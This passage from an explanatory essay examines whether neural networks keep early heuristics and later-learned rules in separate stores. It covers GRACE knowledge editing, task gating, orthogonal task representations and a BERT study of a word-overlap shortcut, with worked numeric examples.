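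Other results make it likely that much of the gap is real. When allowed to reason before answering, models designed for reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but not recalled, and at most about 20 per cent of the facts they had not stored. Nearly all the models did worse on reverse questions, but not when the right answer was among several options. Rewording a question made no significant difference. So recall depends on context, but apparently more on whether the question contains a useful cue than on its exact wording.

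Misleading context can also make a model give wrong answers about facts it recalls easily. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen3 model on 995 questions it had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Its accuracy fell from 100 to 33.8 per cent when they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer. The drops were much smaller in the main experiments. In one of them, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 points on facts where it also knew the related facts well, and by 28.8 points where it knew them less well.

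The wrong answer came from the prompt, so none of this requires a second store. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows even more clearly that context can select an answer without one. Ki and colleagues gave eight models two documents in different languages that contradicted each other about a recent event. The models tended to follow the document in the language of the question. Ki and colleagues had excluded questions the models could answer without documents, so the language was probably selecting between two accounts found only in the prompt.

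### A gate that someone built

Some knowledge editors do have separate stores, because their designers added them. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, describe one that leaves all the model's weights unchanged and attaches a list of corrections to one layer. Each entry in the list has a key k, a replacement value v and a radius ε. When a question comes in, GRACE works as follows:

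1. The lower layers process the question as usual and produce the activity h that enters the chosen layer.
2. GRACE measures the distance from h to every stored key and finds the nearest one.
3. If h lies within that key's radius, GRACE passes v to the next layer in place of the layer's own output.
4. Otherwise the layer does what it always did.

If f is the original layer and k is the nearest key, the whole gate is

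output = v if ‖h − k‖ < ε, and f(h) otherwise.

In the worked example of a ROME edit, Marie Curie's key was (1, 0), and the edit also changed the output for another scientist, whose key was (0.6, 0.8). Suppose GRACE instead stores Curie's key with a radius of 0.5 and a value that leads to "krypton". A reworded question about Curie might give h = (1.2, 0.3), which is 0.36 from the stored key and within the radius, so the model answers "krypton". The other scientist's key is 0.89 away, outside the radius, so the edit leaves the output for that scientist unchanged.

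To add a correction, GRACE stores the activity from the question that went wrong as a new key and finds v with 100 gradient steps. If another correction is close to an existing key and has the same answer, GRACE widens the existing radius instead. If it has a different answer, GRACE sets both radii to half the distance between the keys so the two regions don't overlap.

After GRACE made 1,000 corrections to a small question-answering model, the model scored 0.96 out of 1 on the corrected questions, and its score on its original test fell only from 0.72 to 0.69. With ordinary fine-tuning, it scored 0.82 on the corrected questions and 0.56 on the original test. GRACE needed only 137 keys for the 1,000 corrections, so many corrections shared a key.

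Storing new knowledge separately can still cause what looks like forgetting. GRACE keeps corrections in a separate list and never changes the model's weights. After it corrected a model that sorted court cases by topic, accuracy on old cases fell from 0.99 to 0.81. Since the weights hadn't changed, the whole drop must have come from the gate, which decides when to use the list, sending old cases there. Deleting the list would bring accuracy back to 0.99.

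The gate can also wrongly choose the original weights over the added memory. SERAC and WISE are two other editors that choose between the two. Hartvigsen and colleagues adapted SERAC for their experiments, and their version still scored 0.72 on the original test but scored 0.31 on the corrected questions, the same as before any corrections.

GRACE provides a useful standard for a separate store. One can predict which inputs will open the gate, delete the list to remove the new answers without changing the old ones, and change the old fact in the bypassed layer without changing the stored value. (The model that accepted claims inside a special tag also had a gate, but only one stored answer.) Even in GRACE, though, the old and new answers rely on the same layers below and above the gate, so separate stores don't have to be separate all the way through the network.

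### Dividing a network between tasks

Designers can also divide up the network itself. As *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* explains, training on a second task can erase the first because weights that solve one won't necessarily solve the other. Different units for each task would avoid this. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* describes a network that does so with a signal telling each unit which task is under way. The output of a unit is

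output = max(0, signal from the input + signal from the task).

Suppose a unit receives 0.8 from the input, and the task signal is +2 during the first task and −2 during the second. Its output is then 2.8 in the first task and 0 in the second. While the output is 0, small changes to the unit's weights don't affect the loss, so training on the second task doesn't change them. When the experimenters manually set each unit's task signals to have opposite signs in the two tasks, the network learned the second task without forgetting the first.

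An ordinary network developed a similar division by itself when it was trained on a mix of the two tasks, but it forgot the first task when it was trained on one after the other. This weakens the idea that an old intuition gets its own store, because someone who learns Newton's principle years after the push rule is also learning one after the other. A language model's pretraining is closer to the mixed training, since it combines many kinds of text, but it usually has no explicit signal for which kind comes next.

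Masse and colleagues (2018) used gating to give each task in a long series a largely separate set of units. Flesch and colleagues (2022) studied a less obvious division, in which two tasks produce patterns of activity that are *orthogonal*, or at right angles to each other.

A tiny memory with two weights shows how this can work. Let the weights be (3, 1), and let the key be (1, 1) for one task and (1, −1) for the other. The memory multiplies each weight by the matching number in the key and adds the results:

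The first task gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4, and the second gives 3 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 2.

Setting either weight to zero would make both answers wrong. But subtracting (2, 2) from the weights leaves (1, −1), which gives 0 for the first task and still 2 for the second. So the tasks have separate stores, although both use every weight. An experimenter who switches off single neurons or weights would miss stores like these.

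### Does the separation follow the order of learning?

Howe and Wingate's models divide knowledge by vocabulary, language or format, and designers build in divisions between tasks or between edited and unedited inputs. None of these divisions shows that a model stores an early intuition separately from the principle that corrects it. In Howe and Wingate's experiments, the parallel versions don't conflict, and the model learns them at the same time.

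However, the two kinds of division could coincide. If stories tend to follow the push rule and textbooks teach Newton's principle, a model that keeps stories apart from textbooks will appear to keep intuition apart from science. Testing the model on a textbook on impetus physics would distinguish the two. The model would treat it like other textbooks if it separates by format, but like the stories if it separates intuition from principle.

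None of the language-model studies described here finds a double dissociation between an old heuristic and a new rule. The nearest result comes from *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller, 2025), which compares ordinary grammar with invented rules based on counting words. One rule makes "doesn't" the fifth word, as in "a woman reads a doesn't chapter". Six models were given ten examples of a grammar in the prompt and then judged new sentences.

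The experimenters identified the neurons that mattered most for ordinary grammar and those that mattered most for the counting rules, and replaced their activity with its average. Disabling either set generally did more harm to judgements about the kind of grammar it mattered most for. But two of the six models did not show this pattern, and it was less consistent for Japanese sentences than for English and Italian ones. The models also had to pick up the counting rules from the prompt, so these results are weak evidence about how a model stores two rules that it learned in training.

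Only one of these studies follows a heuristic and a later rule inside a language model. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One shortcut is to answer yes whenever the sentences share most of their words. It fails for "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor". BERT's accuracy on ordinary pairs levelled off early in training, but on misleading pairs like this one it began to rise much later.

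Bhaskar and colleagues then removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its answers to ordinary pairs, repeating this 12 times from different random starting points. With 70 per cent of the components gone, the remaining networks still got 74 to 76 per cent of ordinary pairs right but failed on almost all the misleading ones. The later rule can therefore disappear while the heuristic survives, which is half of a double dissociation.

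The other half failed. Nine attention heads appeared in every reduced network, including those from a copy of BERT saved just before it began to handle misleading pairs. Four of these heads linked words that occur in both sentences, as the heuristic requires. Removing them sharply reduced accuracy on the misleading pairs, which should not have happened if they were a separate store for the heuristic. BERT also needed more components to handle these pairs as it learned, whereas a network that groks typically ends up with fewer. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the later rule builds on the heuristic instead of competing with it.

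That is strong evidence against two fully separate mechanisms, but a small separate store is still possible. Finding repeated words is useful for any careful comparison of two sentences. The mistake in the shortcut is the next step, inferring that one sentence follows from the other because they share words. BERT could make that inference with weights that the later rule doesn't use. Removing the heads that find repeated words can't test this, because both rules need them.
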